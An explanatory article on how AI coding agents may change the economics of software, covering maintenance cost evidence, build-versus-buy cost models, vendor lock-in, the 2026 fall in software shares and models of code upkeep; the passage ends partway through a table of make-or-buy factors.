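# How AI coding tools may change the economics of software: production costs, maintenance, lock-in and jobs

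## What software costs to write, maintain and replace

Software is a set of instructions for a computer, which programmers write as source code, a text that people can read and change. The economics of software concerns what it costs to write that code, keep the program working and replace it, and who pays for each. Since about early 2025, coding agents (AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps) have made writing code much cheaper. Their effect on the other costs is less clear. Some people expect customers to start building the programs they now buy. Others reply that maintenance has always cost more than writing, or worry about the free, shared code that most programs depend on. These arguments all rely on a few older ideas about software costs, some much better supported than others.

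### The first copy and the rest

Most of the cost of a program goes into the first copy. Working out what the program should do, writing it, testing it and correcting it take much the same labour whether ten people use the result or ten million. Each further copy costs almost nothing, because a computer duplicates the file. A software company has no equivalent of the steel a car maker must buy for every car, although it does pay for servers if it runs the program on its own machines. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, give this as a large part of why firms have bought software, because a vendor can spread its development costs over many customers and a firm building for itself cannot.

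Suppose a program for handling staff expenses costs $300,000 to write and $60,000 a year to maintain, or $600,000 over five years. A vendor with 1,000 customers can cover that with $120 a year from each, before adding sales, support and profit. A firm that builds the same program for its own use bears the whole $600,000. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of writing the program by 90%, to $30,000, but doesn't change the cost of maintenance. The firm's five-year cost falls by only 45%, to $330,000. The vendor's cost per customer also falls by 45%, from $600 to $330, so the firm's cost is still a thousand times as high. Building looks better if the firm needs only a few of the product's functions and can write a far smaller program, or if AI makes maintenance cheaper too.

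### Maintenance

The $60,000 a year in the example pays for maintenance, which is all work on a program after its first release (the first packaged version made available to users). Repairs are the smaller part of this work. SWEBOK's *Chapter 5*, part of a reference guide to software engineering, distinguishes four kinds of maintenance. Corrective maintenance fixes discovered faults, such as an invoicing program adding up a bill wrongly. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program usable when its environment changes, such as when a new version of the operating system comes out. Perfective maintenance adds functions, speeds the program up or improves its documentation. Preventive maintenance removes hidden faults before they do harm.

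The best-known figures on how maintenance effort is divided come from a survey of 487 data-processing organisations that Benet Lientz and Burton Swanson, two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, began in late 1977. Later writers have quoted it in several incompatible versions. DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* reports, from the pair's 1980 book, that 21.7% of maintenance effort went to fixing faults, 23.6% to adapting software to changes in its environment and 41.8% to enhancements for users. Cutting maintenance costs therefore largely means making software cheaper to extend.

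Even a small change can take a long time. According to SWEBOK, about half of all maintenance effort goes into understanding the program before changing it. After the change, someone has to test for regressions, which are failures in something that worked before.

### How much of the cost comes later

According to a rule of thumb, 60 to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after the first version. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) gives that as the most common range, with published estimates running from 40 to 80%, and credits it to Lientz and Swanson, the software engineer Barry Boehm and the later writer Robert Glass. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems maintain code, repeats the 60 to 80% range as established in the classic literature. If the rule holds, even a free first version would save only 20 to 40% of the total.

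The evidence behind the rule is thin. Schneidewind's *The State of Software Maintenance* (1987) reports that Lientz and Swanson found departments spent about half of their application staff's time on maintenance. This share of a department's working hours can't be converted into a share of one program's lifetime cost, because a department that looks after forty old programs while writing one new one may spend most of its time on maintenance even if each old program needs only an occasional afternoon of work. Teaching slides such as the University of Washington's *Software evolution is costly* nevertheless cite the two researchers for a figure of 60% of total life-cycle costs.

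Boehm's figure of over 60% for maintenance dates back to at least 1976 and was an estimate and a prediction. The University of Central Florida's *Software Maintenance*, which repeats the figure, cautions against taking exact numbers from so old an estimate. Later sources do not settle maintenance's share either. Koskinen's *Software Maintenance Costs* (2015) lists eight published shares, from over 50% to over 90%, but they are shares of different things, including staff time, a computing department's whole budget and all spending on software. Minkiewicz, in *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, says that people generally believe the share is 65 to 85% but that very few studies have examined it.

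*Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017), a blog analysis, calculates a lower figure from actual data. It combines two data sets on IBM mainframe software, one on how long programs lived and one on what they cost to maintain, and finds about 81 cents of maintenance for every dollar of development, or roughly 45% of the total. It suggests that the folklore about higher maintenance costs comes from survivorship bias. Most programs are retired early and cost little to maintain, while a few live long and cost a lot, so the programs still running at any moment are mostly the long-lived ones. By the blog's figures, maintenance will cost more than development for 79% of the programs under maintenance at any moment, and more than five times as much for 51%.

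This evidence is also weak. The data cover one company's mainframes, and the calculation assumes that a program costs the same to maintain every year. A reader of the blog also objected that some programs may have been retired early because they were hard to maintain. Still, the basic point that maintenance's share of the cost depends largely on lifespan seems right. No single percentage can describe both a script thrown away after a month, which costs almost nothing to maintain, and a payroll system in its twentieth year, when nearly all the spending is on maintenance.

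### Why programs in use keep changing

Finished programs need continued work even though code does not wear out. The usual explanation comes from Meir Lehman, who began studying IBM's programming practice in 1969 and later formulated a set of "laws of software evolution". Under the law of continuing change, a program in use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Under the law of increasing complexity, a large program's structure deteriorates and its complexity grows as people change it, unless someone works to prevent it.

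Lehman's laws concern programs that take over some human activity. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's 1980 paper, explains that these programs become part of the world they model. Once a clinic takes bookings online, patients want to cancel online too, and the receptionists' work changes, which leads to further requests. A program that solves a fully specified problem, such as finding the square root of a number, can be correct and finished, and the laws do not apply to it. Lehman advised judging whether a program is worth having by its total lifetime cost, not by its development cost alone.

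Lehman's law of continuing change has held up better than his law of increasing complexity. He based the first version of the laws on a single IBM operating system. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the research that followed, including nine studies of open-source programs. All nine supported continuing change, but most went against increasing complexity. The second result is open to some doubt, because many of the studies measured only how fast the code grew and inferred from steady or accelerating growth that complexity was not slowing development. The law also allows for a project to stay manageable if its developers tidy the code as they go. It seems safest to treat continuing change as well established, and growing complexity as a risk that depends on how much upkeep a program gets.

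### Shortcuts, shared code and the cost of leaving

Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra future work that a shortcut or fault left in the code will cause. If a programmer in a hurry types the sales tax rate into forty places in an invoicing program, the program works, but when the rate changes someone has to find and update all forty.

Some maintenance work comes from changes to a program's dependencies, which are the pieces of software, usually written by someone else, that it needs in order to run. The invoicing program, for example, may use a ready-made component to produce PDF files. If the component's developers change how it works, or discover a security flaw in it, everyone who relies on it has to make an update. Many dependencies are open-source, which means anyone may use, change and share their source code under its licence. The Firefox web browser is also open-source.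 The people who look after an open-source project, review contributions and publish its releases are called its maintainers, and many are unpaid.

A customer can hand most of this work to a vendor. Software as a service (SaaS) is software that the vendor runs and the customer rents, usually at a price per user. A firm with thirty staff might pay for thirty accounts in an online bookkeeping package and never install an update itself.

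A customer who rents software faces a switching cost, which is everything the customer must spend or give up to move to another product. To leave its bookkeeping package, the firm would have to export years of records, retrain its staff and rebuild the connections to its bank and payroll. Economists speak of lock-in when the switching cost is high enough to keep customers with a product they would otherwise leave. A system of record, the program that holds an organisation's authoritative data, such as its accounts or customer list, is an obvious candidate for lock-in. AI will not necessarily weaken lock-in. Klotz points out that vendors have the same tools as their customers and are using AI to tie their products more closely to each customer's way of working.

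Some products also benefit from network effects, meaning they become more useful to each user as more people use them. A messaging app is useful because one's friends are on it, so a technically better app with no users has little value. Cheaper code makes the app easier to copy, but it doesn't bring the app's users to the copy.

### From autocomplete to agents

AI programming tools have come in roughly three generations. The first was autocomplete, which suggests the next line or block of code as a programmer types. Early versions of GitHub Copilot worked this way, and the programmer still decided what to write and where. In the second generation, an agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches, corrects it and approves its steps. In the third, the developer hands over a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug, and comes back later to review the proposed change.

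*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that uses tools in a loop to complete a given goal. Given a task, the model outputs a request for an action, such as reading a file or running the project's tests. The program around the model carries out the action, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model marks the task as done. An agent can therefore run its own code and try again when a test fails, which plain autocomplete cannot do.

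The boundary between the second and third generations is blurry. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) treats AI tools inside a programmer's editor and autonomous agents as two separate things to measure, but many products can work either way. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from a developer approving every action to nearly complete autonomy. Developers who want to supervise agents less tend to give them more written instructions. Many projects now contain files of standing instructions for agents, such as how to build the program or which conventions to follow. Keeping these files up to date is a small new kind of maintenance, and *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) examines how developers do it.

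### Capability, price and adoption

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR uses a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and records how long skilled people take to attempt most of them. It then estimates the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" measures difficulty in human hours, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

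Malo and colleagues find from METR's data that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% interval: 102 to 154 days), or grown roughly sevenfold each year. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. The highest estimate is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. At an 80% success rate, the same model manages tasks of 3.1 hours. All eight frontier models released after the first coding agents of February 2025 had longer horizons than the trend among earlier models predicted, and the typical one had 3.6 times the predicted horizon.

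The series stops in April 2026, partly because the models have become too capable for the test. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the task set as nearly saturated. The kind of task in the set is a more serious limit for anyone interested in maintenance. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR compares the agents with a new hire or an outside contractor, not with someone who knows the program well. Maintaining an old program is often messier, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Their results also drop substantially when the scoring covers the quality of the whole piece of work instead of automatic checks alone.

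In Vibe Code Bench, a model gets a short description of a web application and up to five hours to build it, and automated tests then operate the result as a user would. Nine recent models that Malo and colleagues selected in October 2026 scored between 86% and 92%. These scores are averages over many tests, so they do not mean that nine applications in ten were entirely correct. The models also worked in a prepared environment, which removed some of the set-up a customer would face. Even so, an agent can now often produce a working first version of a modest web application from a short description.

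The price of a given level of performance has fallen faster than the horizon has grown. On a set of 225 programming exercises from Aider, an open-source coding tool, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a drop of about 39 times in eight months. A developer's bill may not fall as much, because developers who always switch to the newest model or hand over larger and larger tasks can spend as much as before.

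Adoption is harder to measure, because autocomplete leaves no trace in finished code and agents leave one only sometimes. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for instruction files written for agents and lines crediting them. They estimate that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Younger projects were more likely to have adopted them, but large and mature projects used agents about as often as small ones. In September 2026, Malo and colleagues counted 16.46 million public commits (recorded changes to a program's code) that credited an AI tool, almost 20 times the count a year earlier. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, accounted for 87% of these commits. The count misses developers who turn off the credit line and includes some duplicates, so it is a more reliable measure of the trend than of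 the total. The commits that Robbes and colleagues examined by hand were mostly new features and bug fixes, and agent-assisted commits were generally larger than those that people wrote alone.

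## The view that customers will build what they now buy

Malo and colleagues argue that as AI agents improve, software companies may lose business because customers will build their own programs. A vendor's product has to suit thousands of customers, but each customer uses only part of it. An organisation may pay for a professional image editor and use it only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. A small program that does those jobs could replace the editor for that organisation, even if nobody else would want to buy it.

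The customer also has some advantages over an outside developer. Its staff know how they work, they hold the data, and they can often tell whether a result is right. Until recently, the customer had to pay programmers to turn that knowledge into software, which usually cost far more than a subscription. If agents do most of the programming, and open-source components supply some of the code, a small in-house team may be enough to build it.

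The ability to check results matters a lot when customers build their own software. Malo and colleagues cite a physicist who supervised a coding agent working on scientific software. The agent's code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist saw that one of its calculations was physically invalid. A customer without that knowledge of physics might have trusted the code.

*When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?*, an article by the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, describes a 70-person electronics manufacturer in Hong Kong whose managing director is replacing all the business software the company rents with programs written by AI agents. For the staff-records system, the HR manager spent two hours describing attendance, leave and onboarding to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude turned the interview into requirements and a list of tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,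 and 48 hours later the company had a working system. The director, who never reads the code, is saving tens of thousands of dollars a month in fees, and staff work faster because the programs match how the company operates.

This is one enthusiast's account of very new systems, so it is weak evidence of how they will hold up over several years. Forrester doubts that many organisations could copy him, because few understand their own work clearly enough to describe it. A large bank would also have to settle who owns each program and who is accountable when it fails.

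A more modest example is Lucid, a software company whose product team looked at commercial tools for researching customer accounts and then built its own, called Archie. According to Malo and colleagues, Lucid mentions usage charges, code review, security work and uncertainty about maintenance. Any fair comparison with a subscription has to include these.

### Comparing the costs

Malo and colleagues compare buying and building for one customer and one workflow (a particular job the software supports) over a fixed number of months. On the buying side:

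*Cost of buying = price + integration + administration + lock-in*

The price is the total of the payments over the period. Integration means connecting the product to the customer's other systems, and administration means managing it. Lock-in adds costs such as a price rise that the customer accepts because leaving would cost even more. On the building side:

*Cost of building = implementation + verification + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected failures*

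Implementation is the cost of writing the program, including AI model fees. Verification covers checking that the program does what the customer needs, and migration covers moving to it from the old product. Hosting is the cost of running the program, which includes AI fees only if the program itself uses a model. Many programs that agents write do not. Expected failures are the damage from failures, weighted by how likely they are. Klotz points out that the builder bears this cost alone, because companies that sell AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code.

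Better agents should make implementation cheaper. Malo and colleagues leave open whether verification, maintenance and failures will also become cheaper. In their equations, the costs of migration and hosting do not depend on the agents' ability.

Building software is worthwhile if it costs less than buying it, after adjusting for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. Malo and colleagues use the term "software substitution frontier" for the set of workflows where building is a credible alternative. This set differs between customers because a team that can check the output itself has lower verification costs. As building gets cheaper, it should become a credible alternative first for narrow jobs, such as recording a screen or merging PDF files, and later, if at all, for large, regulated or closely connected systems.

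The equations list the quantities someone would have to measure, but Malo and colleagues do not estimate them. They propose a direct test but have not carried it out. Whoever runs it would set the workflow and the standard of acceptance before an agent starts, then record every cost, including staff time and later maintenance. Repeating the test over time would show whether the frontier is moving.

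To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a firm rents a project-tracking tool for 50 people at $20 each per month and expects to need it for three years. The table compares renting the tool with building a replacement under different assumptions. For simplicity, it sets integration and lock-in costs to zero.

| Three-year cost | Buy | Build, $500 a month to run and maintain | Build, $1,000 a month to run and maintain | Build at pre-agent coding costs |
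|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Subscription | $36,000 | – | – | – |
| Administration | $6,000 | – | – | – |
| Implementation | – | $6,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Verification | – | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Migration | – | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Hosting and maintenance | – | $18,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| Expected failures | – | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$42,000** | **$40,000** | **$58,000** | **$94,000** |

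Before agents, building would have cost more than twice as much as buying. With agents, building saves $2,000, but it stays cheaper than buying only if the program costs no more than about $555 a month to run and maintain. At $1,000 a month, building would cost more than buying even if agents wrote and checked the program for free, because the other costs would come to $44,000.

The comparison also depends on the number of users. Each extra user adds $720 to the cost of a three-year subscription but may add very little to the cost of the firm's own program. Buying would be slightly cheaper than building for 47 users, but for 100 it would cost $78,000, almost twice as much. However, a larger firm may need a more complicated program and can often negotiate a discount on the subscription.

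### Lower prices without cancellations

A customer can gain from cheaper coding without building anything. At pre-agent costs, the vendor in the example could charge almost $49 per user before building became cheaper than buying. With agents, that limit falls to just under $19. If the vendor cuts its price from $20 to $18.50, the firm has no financial reason to leave.

Malo and colleagues suggest that vendors may notice this pressure on prices before any other effect. If so, counting cancelled subscriptions or in-house replacements would miss much of the change. But a customer's threat to build a replacement works only if the vendor believes it, so it should be strongest for products that customers could plausibly rebuild.

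In a widely read scenario from February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research imagined a corporate buyer threatening to replace a vendor with AI tools. The vendor had planned to raise the price by 5%, but the buyer renewed at a 30% discount (summarised in gu-log's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, 2026).

Buyers have also taken a harder line with software vendors, Kell (2026) reports in *Amid the 'SaaSpocalypse,' CIOs and CTOs take a harder line*. Allegra Driscoll, chief technology officer of the credit card provider Bread Financial, does not sign agreements on AI features for longer than a year, and says the company could replace products from two AI start-ups as it develops its own AI platform. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security firm Ledger, says rebuilding the functions of Workday's business software might be possible in theory but would take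 far more effort than it is worth. Guillemet would still consider switching to a cheaper and better rival.

It is unclear whether customers are gaining bargaining power overall. Gartner, another research firm, describes a "rare window of renewed buyer leverage" and links it to disruption from AI and slower growth in the SaaS market. Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* describes vendors gaining leverage by charging for usage. Customers try out a new feature freely, and their usage becomes the starting point for the next contract. Neither assessment separates the threat that customers will build their own software from other influences on prices, such as competition between vendors.

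### The fall in software shares

Investors began to take the threat to software companies seriously in early 2026. In January, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that the company said it had built largely with its own coding tools. It then released add-ons for particular professions, including law. On 5 February, Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters that the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen for seven sessions in a row and lost about $1 trillion in value since 28 January. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, had their largest ever one-day fall that week.

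Larger figures for the losses cover a longer period. iTiger's *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* puts them at about $2 trillion since the index's peak in October 2025, with half of that in the latest two weeks. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reports that the index fell by more than 26% between late January and its April low. The sell-off became known as the "SaaSpocalypse".

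Demonstrations and speculation added to the alarm. Journalists at CNBC used AI tools to rebuild the main functions of the project-management product Monday.com over a weekend. Monday.com's shares then fell sharply, according to The Next Web's *Is the 'SaaSpocalypse' a myth?*. Citrini's scenario spread widely on Wall Street, and the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. Lichtenberg (2026) calls the scenario a "highly speculative piece of financial fiction" in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

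The companies' results gave little sign of customers leaving. Chessum (2026), in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*, notes that many leading software companies' shares fell by roughly 20 to 40% even though most firms reported growing revenue and met or beat earnings forecasts. Paul Wick, the chief investment officer of Seligman Investments, told Struta (2026) that there was no real sign of corporations replacing large vendors' software with their own AI-written programs. The investors' fear could still be reasonable, because a share price depends on profits many years ahead, and a company could have excellent results in 2026 but lose half its customers in 2030.

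Investors had other reasons to sell. Struta points to slower growth since the pandemic boom, heavy use of shares to pay staff, and customers moving their technology budgets to AI. Singh and Ahmed describe a wider move out of technology shares. Layoffs at customers also hurt any vendor that charges per user. Agents could have the same effect by doing work that people used to do in the vendor's product, even if no customer writes a replacement. We therefore cannot infer from the fall in share prices how much software investors expected customers to build.

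Software shares have since recovered. Jose reports that by 6 October the index had reached its highest level since November 2025 and was up 5% for the year. Forecasts of the sector's 2026 earnings growth had risen from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. In late November, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026), an Arabic version of a Financial Times article, reported that software shares had performed about as well as chip shares since the start of the year.

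The recovery is evidence against a rapid loss of customers, but it doesn't rule out a slow one. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centre capacity might make AI coding a greater threat.

### Shared services and custom applications

In a milder version of the view, customers leave the standard application but keep the vendor. Fowler (2026) argues in *SaaS Isn't Dead. Sameness Is* that thousands of companies use much the same application mainly because separate versions used to cost too much. A firm with an unusual sales process could spend millions on its own customer-management system, or buy a standard one and adapt its process to fit, and most firms sensibly bought the standard one.

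Vendors let customers choose settings but discouraged them from changing the code, because someone would then have to reconcile the customer's version with each update. After several years of this, the customer could be stuck on an old version that nobody fully understood. Fowler thinks there is much less reason for this rule once custom code is cheap.

Fowler divides business software into slow and fast layers. The slow layers contain what should stay stable, such as identities and permissions, official records, regulatory rules and the movement of money. The fast layers contain screens, reports, approval steps and other things a team may want to change next week. A vendor could run the slow layers for all its customers and generate different fast layers for each. He predicts that one service may support ten thousand different applications.

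Payroll shows why vendors might survive. An agent can write the screens where managers enter working hours, but the firm still needs someone to follow changes in tax law, pay the staff, file with governments and take responsibility for mistakes. Fowler suggests that vendors may come to charge per employee or per filing, since fewer people will log in.

Fowler also thinks the world could have more software but fewer software companies. An insurer might generate twenty internal programs in a year, three of which replace subscriptions. The amount of software would then rise while spending on commercial products fell.

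Fowler raises several of the strongest objections himself. New employees often already know a common product, consultants specialise in it, and thousands of customers find its faults together. A vendor may also struggle to support ten thousand different applications, or to show that they all meet a security standard. Fowler proposes running them in a common environment with shared permissions, monitoring and tests. Cloud companies already do something similar, hosting millions of different programs on standard infrastructure.

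The plan depends on replacing old code instead of repairing it. If a customer's needs change, the vendor updates a record of what the application should do and has an agent rewrite the application from that record. Fowler admits that this is a very large assumption, because an incomplete or outdated record will produce the wrong program. Many organisations would struggle to keep such records, since how a program handles odd cases is often documented only in its code. Fowler gives a plausible design but no example of a vendor running its whole business this way.

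### What to look for

If customers start building what they now buy, vendors of narrow tools should lose business first. Forrester expects the most pressure on products that mainly package a simple workflow, and less on products such as Workday's, which contain employment rules for many jurisdictions. Klotz compares the costs and risks for each type of software and reaches a similar conclusion. He finds building most attractive for simple utilities and for custom programs that give a firm an advantage over its rivals. He concludes that firms should mostly keep buying regulated systems and those they cannot operate without. These expectations are based on reasoning, and the evidence so far from purchasing data and surveys is mixed.

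Malo and colleagues set dates by which the change should become visible. By 2028, the share of surveyed in-house builders who say they are replacing paid vendors should exceed the 2026 figure of 18.6%. By 2031, more exposed vendors should show more pressure on user numbers, prices, packaging or revenue than less exposed ones. They treat the near-total disappearance of paid application software by 2036 as an extreme hypothesis, not a forecast. Malo and colleagues accept that the strong form of their warning is wrong if agents keep improving but the replacement of paid vendors stays flat through these dates.

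If the only effect were pressure on prices, renewals would instead get cheaper and few customers would cancel. Fowler's version could leave total spending on vendors unchanged. Its signs would be vendors charging by transaction rather than by user, and customers of the same vendor using visibly different applications.

### Vendors can use agents too

Vendors save money on coding too, and Klotz expects them to spend most of the savings on new features and closer connections between products, and to use little of the money to lower prices. A firm that copies this year's product may find next year that the original does much more.

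That reply is strong for customers who want the new features, but much weaker for an organisation that only crops pictures and removes backgrounds, which gains nothing from a more capable image editor. Lower coding costs may also help new vendors enter the market with simple, inexpensive products. That would hurt established vendors but give customers less reason to build their own software, because they could buy a small tool for a few dollars a month.

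A vendor can spread the cost of the first version over many customers, but this advantage also matters less when that version is cheap. A firm that can write an adequate program for $6,000 may not care that the vendor's cost per customer is far lower. The vendor keeps a larger advantage in maintenance. It can fix a security flaw once for all its customers, while every firm with its own program has to find and fix its own flaws. The Next Web adds that maintaining an in-house program tends to fall to the few employees who understand it, so a firm that stops relying on a vendor may become dependent on people who can resign.

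## The view that upkeep, not coding, is the main cost

A firm that builds its own programs also has to maintain them, and some people expect this to use up most of what it saves on coding. Klotz supports this view with the 60 to 80% rule for maintenance, but the evidence for that rule is thin. The software consultant James Shore doesn't rely on the rule in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (May 2026). He argues that every month of coding adds to the code a team has to maintain, so a team that writes code faster also fills up its time with maintenance faster.

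Shore counts only bug fixes, cleanup and dependency updates as maintenance. SWEBOK's definition also includes new features, so "upkeep" is a better word for Shore's narrower category. Shore imagines a survey in which 50 developers estimate that each month spent writing code leads to 10 days of upkeep in the first year and 5 days in every later year. Shore finds these numbers plausible because start-ups used to call for help five to nine years in, when their teams had almost stopped producing anything new.

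On these figures, a team spends more than half its time on upkeep after 31 months, and after ten years it has about an eighth of its time left for new work. Halving the upkeep each piece of code needs would delay the halfway point to 68 months, and doubling it would bring it forward to 10 months.

Shore then introduces an AI tool in month 36 that doubles the team's output. Output falls back to its old level after 5 months if the new code needs twice as much upkeep as the old, or after 19 months if it needs no more than the old. Giving up the tool doesn't help much, because the extra code is still there. Shore concludes that a team writing code twice as fast must halve the upkeep of each piece, and a team writing three times as fast must cut it to a third.

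The 5-month and 19-month figures compare the team with its own output on the day it adopted the tool, but the team would have slowed down without the tool too. In Shore's 19-month case, the graph shows the AI team falling behind an identical team without AI only at month 86, more than four years after adoption, although a label on the graph gives 40 months.

### A simple model

A simpler model than Shore's, with illustrative figures, shows which parts of the argument remain true. A team has one unit of time a month, and a unit of code is what it could write in a month of full-time work before AI. The team writes *s* units of code per unit of time spent building, so *s* = 1 without AI. Each unit of code then needs *u* units of upkeep time every month, indefinitely. Shore's 5 days of upkeep a year is about 2% of working time, so *u* = 0.02.

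A team with *C* units of code spends *uC* of its time on upkeep and has 1 − *uC* left. It uses that time to write *s*(1 − *uC*) units of new code, which reduces the time left next month. Starting from nothing, after *t* months:

*Share of time left for new work = exp(−s·u·t)*

*Total code = (1 − exp(−s·u·t)) / u*

| | Without AI | Twice as fast, same upkeep | Twice as fast, double upkeep | Twice as fast, half upkeep |
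|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed *s* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Upkeep *u* | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Half the time gone after | 35 months | 17 months | 9 months | 35 months |
| Total code after 1 year | 10.7 | 19.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Total code after 3 years | 25.7 | 38.2 | 23.6 | 51.3 |
| Total code after 5 years | 34.9 | 45.5 | 24.8 | 69.9 |
| Total code can never exceed | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The last row supports Shore's main point. The limit is 1/*u*, whatever the value of *s*. Writing faster gets the team to the limit sooner, but only reducing upkeep raises it. The same applies to a firm that wants to replace its subscriptions. At *u* = 0.02, two employees can maintain at most the programs that would once have taken 100 person-months to write, even if agents write them for free.

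Shore's requirement to halve upkeep is too strict, though. If upkeep per unit stays the same, the faster team adds less new code per month than the slower one from month 35, but it still has more code in total at every date. A team that wants its features two years earlier may accept slowing down later. If upkeep per unit doubles, however, the slower team has more code in total after about 30 months, and the faster team never catches up.

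The model leaves out that real teams retire some code, leave some bugs unfixed or hire more people, and that upkeep per unit may rise as a program grows. The programmer Dave Thomas argues in *Be a Luddite* that agents reduce maintenance costs at first, but that they write far more code than they need to and have to work out how it functions again each time they return to it. Thomas expects them to get worse at maintaining the code as it grows.

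Agents also cost money to run. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) points out that each change an agent makes to a program uses paid computing, so production becomes a recurring expense. Shore's follow-up, *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, accounts for running costs by measuring the cost of each day of work on new features. In its modelled example, this falls from $1,678 to $1,059 when the team adopts AI, returns to the level without AI within nine months, and is about twice that level by year ten. A chief information officer told Shore that the heaviest AI users in a 170-person organisation each ran up $21,000 a month in AI charges, while measured productivity rose 2.1 times.

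### Throwing the code away

A team could avoid much of the upkeep by having agents rewrite the code from requirements, tests and other records, as in the plan for custom applications on shared services. In *Regenerative Software*, Chad Fowler argues for doing this with software in general, on the grounds that the lasting asset is a system's behaviour, its connections to other programs and its tests, not its code. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) calls this approach regeneration. Replacement was already part of Lehman's law of continuing change, under which a program keeps changing until a new version becomes cheaper, and agents may make that happen much sooner.

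Suppose the team in the model rewrites each unit of code every 50 months and does no repairs in between. If checking the new version took no time, upkeep would be 0.02/*s*, so doubling the speed of writing would halve upkeep, as Shore requires. But if checking each unit takes half a month however fast the agents write, upkeep is 0.02 at double speed and 0.012 at ten times the speed, and it can never fall below 0.01. Regeneration therefore keeps upkeep low only if checking gets faster too.

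Treude describes a test by Bartz-Beielstein of repeated regeneration. Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a 239-line module of a forecasting library three times from written records, and all three versions passed the 37 checks. But the records came to 805 lines, more than half of them code for the checks, and someone has to keep the records up to date too. The experiment covered only one small module, and a larger one might need proportionally fewer records.

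One-off replacements have been much larger. Treude cites a project in which agents replaced 86 connected services, about half a million lines of code, with a single program. The team compared the new program with the old services using tests that agents had also written, after discarding a first set that checked nothing. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that an unnamed group used AI to copy the behaviour of the GNU Cobol compiler, which translates programs in an old business language into a form computers can run. The copy took three days and was 70,000 lines long. In both cases the agents had a working program to imitate. Neither case shows what it costs to keep regenerating a program for ten years.

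### What software learns from use

The records may miss things that only the old code contains. In Treude's example, a programmer added a rule for retrying a transaction after a service failed in production, but nobody documented or tested the rule. An agent that rebuilds the service from the records leaves the rule out. The new version passes every test but can fail in the same way again. Chad Fowler favours regeneration but acknowledges this problem in *The Implementation Remembers* (2026). Odd time limits and checks that look like junk are often there because something once went wrong.

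Some critics of home-made software argue that AI cannot generate the reliability that software gains through long use. A new database may work perfectly in a demonstration, but its worst faults may appear only when a machine crashes halfway through saving a record, or when thousands of people change the same data at once. Payment systems and security software have similar problems, and mistakes in them can be catastrophic. The developers of widely used databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL have had decades of real use in which to find such faults.

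This seems right for really new programs. It is less convincing for copies, because the Cobol case suggests that agents can reproduce years of lessons in days if good tests already record them. Agents can also simulate crashes and heavy loads, which may reveal some faults early. But a customer replacing a rented product usually has neither the vendor's code nor its tests, and so has to relearn many of the lessons.

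Upkeep matters more for some programs than for others. Treude cites Kanat-Alexander, who places software on a range from disposable to durable according to the consequences of failure, how many people and systems depend on it, and the costs of rewriting and maintaining it. Of these factors, agents mainly reduce the cost of rewriting. A firm can make a program more disposable by limiting the harm it could do, for example by giving it no access to customer data.

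### Which programs are worth building

Klotz gives the most systematic account of where building makes sense. He takes seven factors from earlier research on make-or-buy decisions (whether a firm should produce something itself or buy it from a supplier) and considers how agents change each one.

| Factor | What agents change | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over the program's life | Writing gets much cheaper and upkeep somewhat cheaper, but AI use and extra checking add costs | Favours building simple programs; little change for critical ones |
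| Competitive advantage | More custom programs become affordable, for rivals too | Favours building where the firm's own data or methods matter |
| Fit with the firm's processes | Agents can write unusual features if someone can describe them clearly | Favours building, unless the needs are unspoken or contradictory |
| Dependence on a supplier | The firm owns its code but relies on an AI provider | Moderately favours building |
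| Speed | A simple program can be ready almost as soon as a subscription | Favours building new kinds of program more than established ones |
| Quality and compliance | Agents still make mistakes in unusual cases, and the firm is responsible for them | Strongly favours buying in regulated fields |
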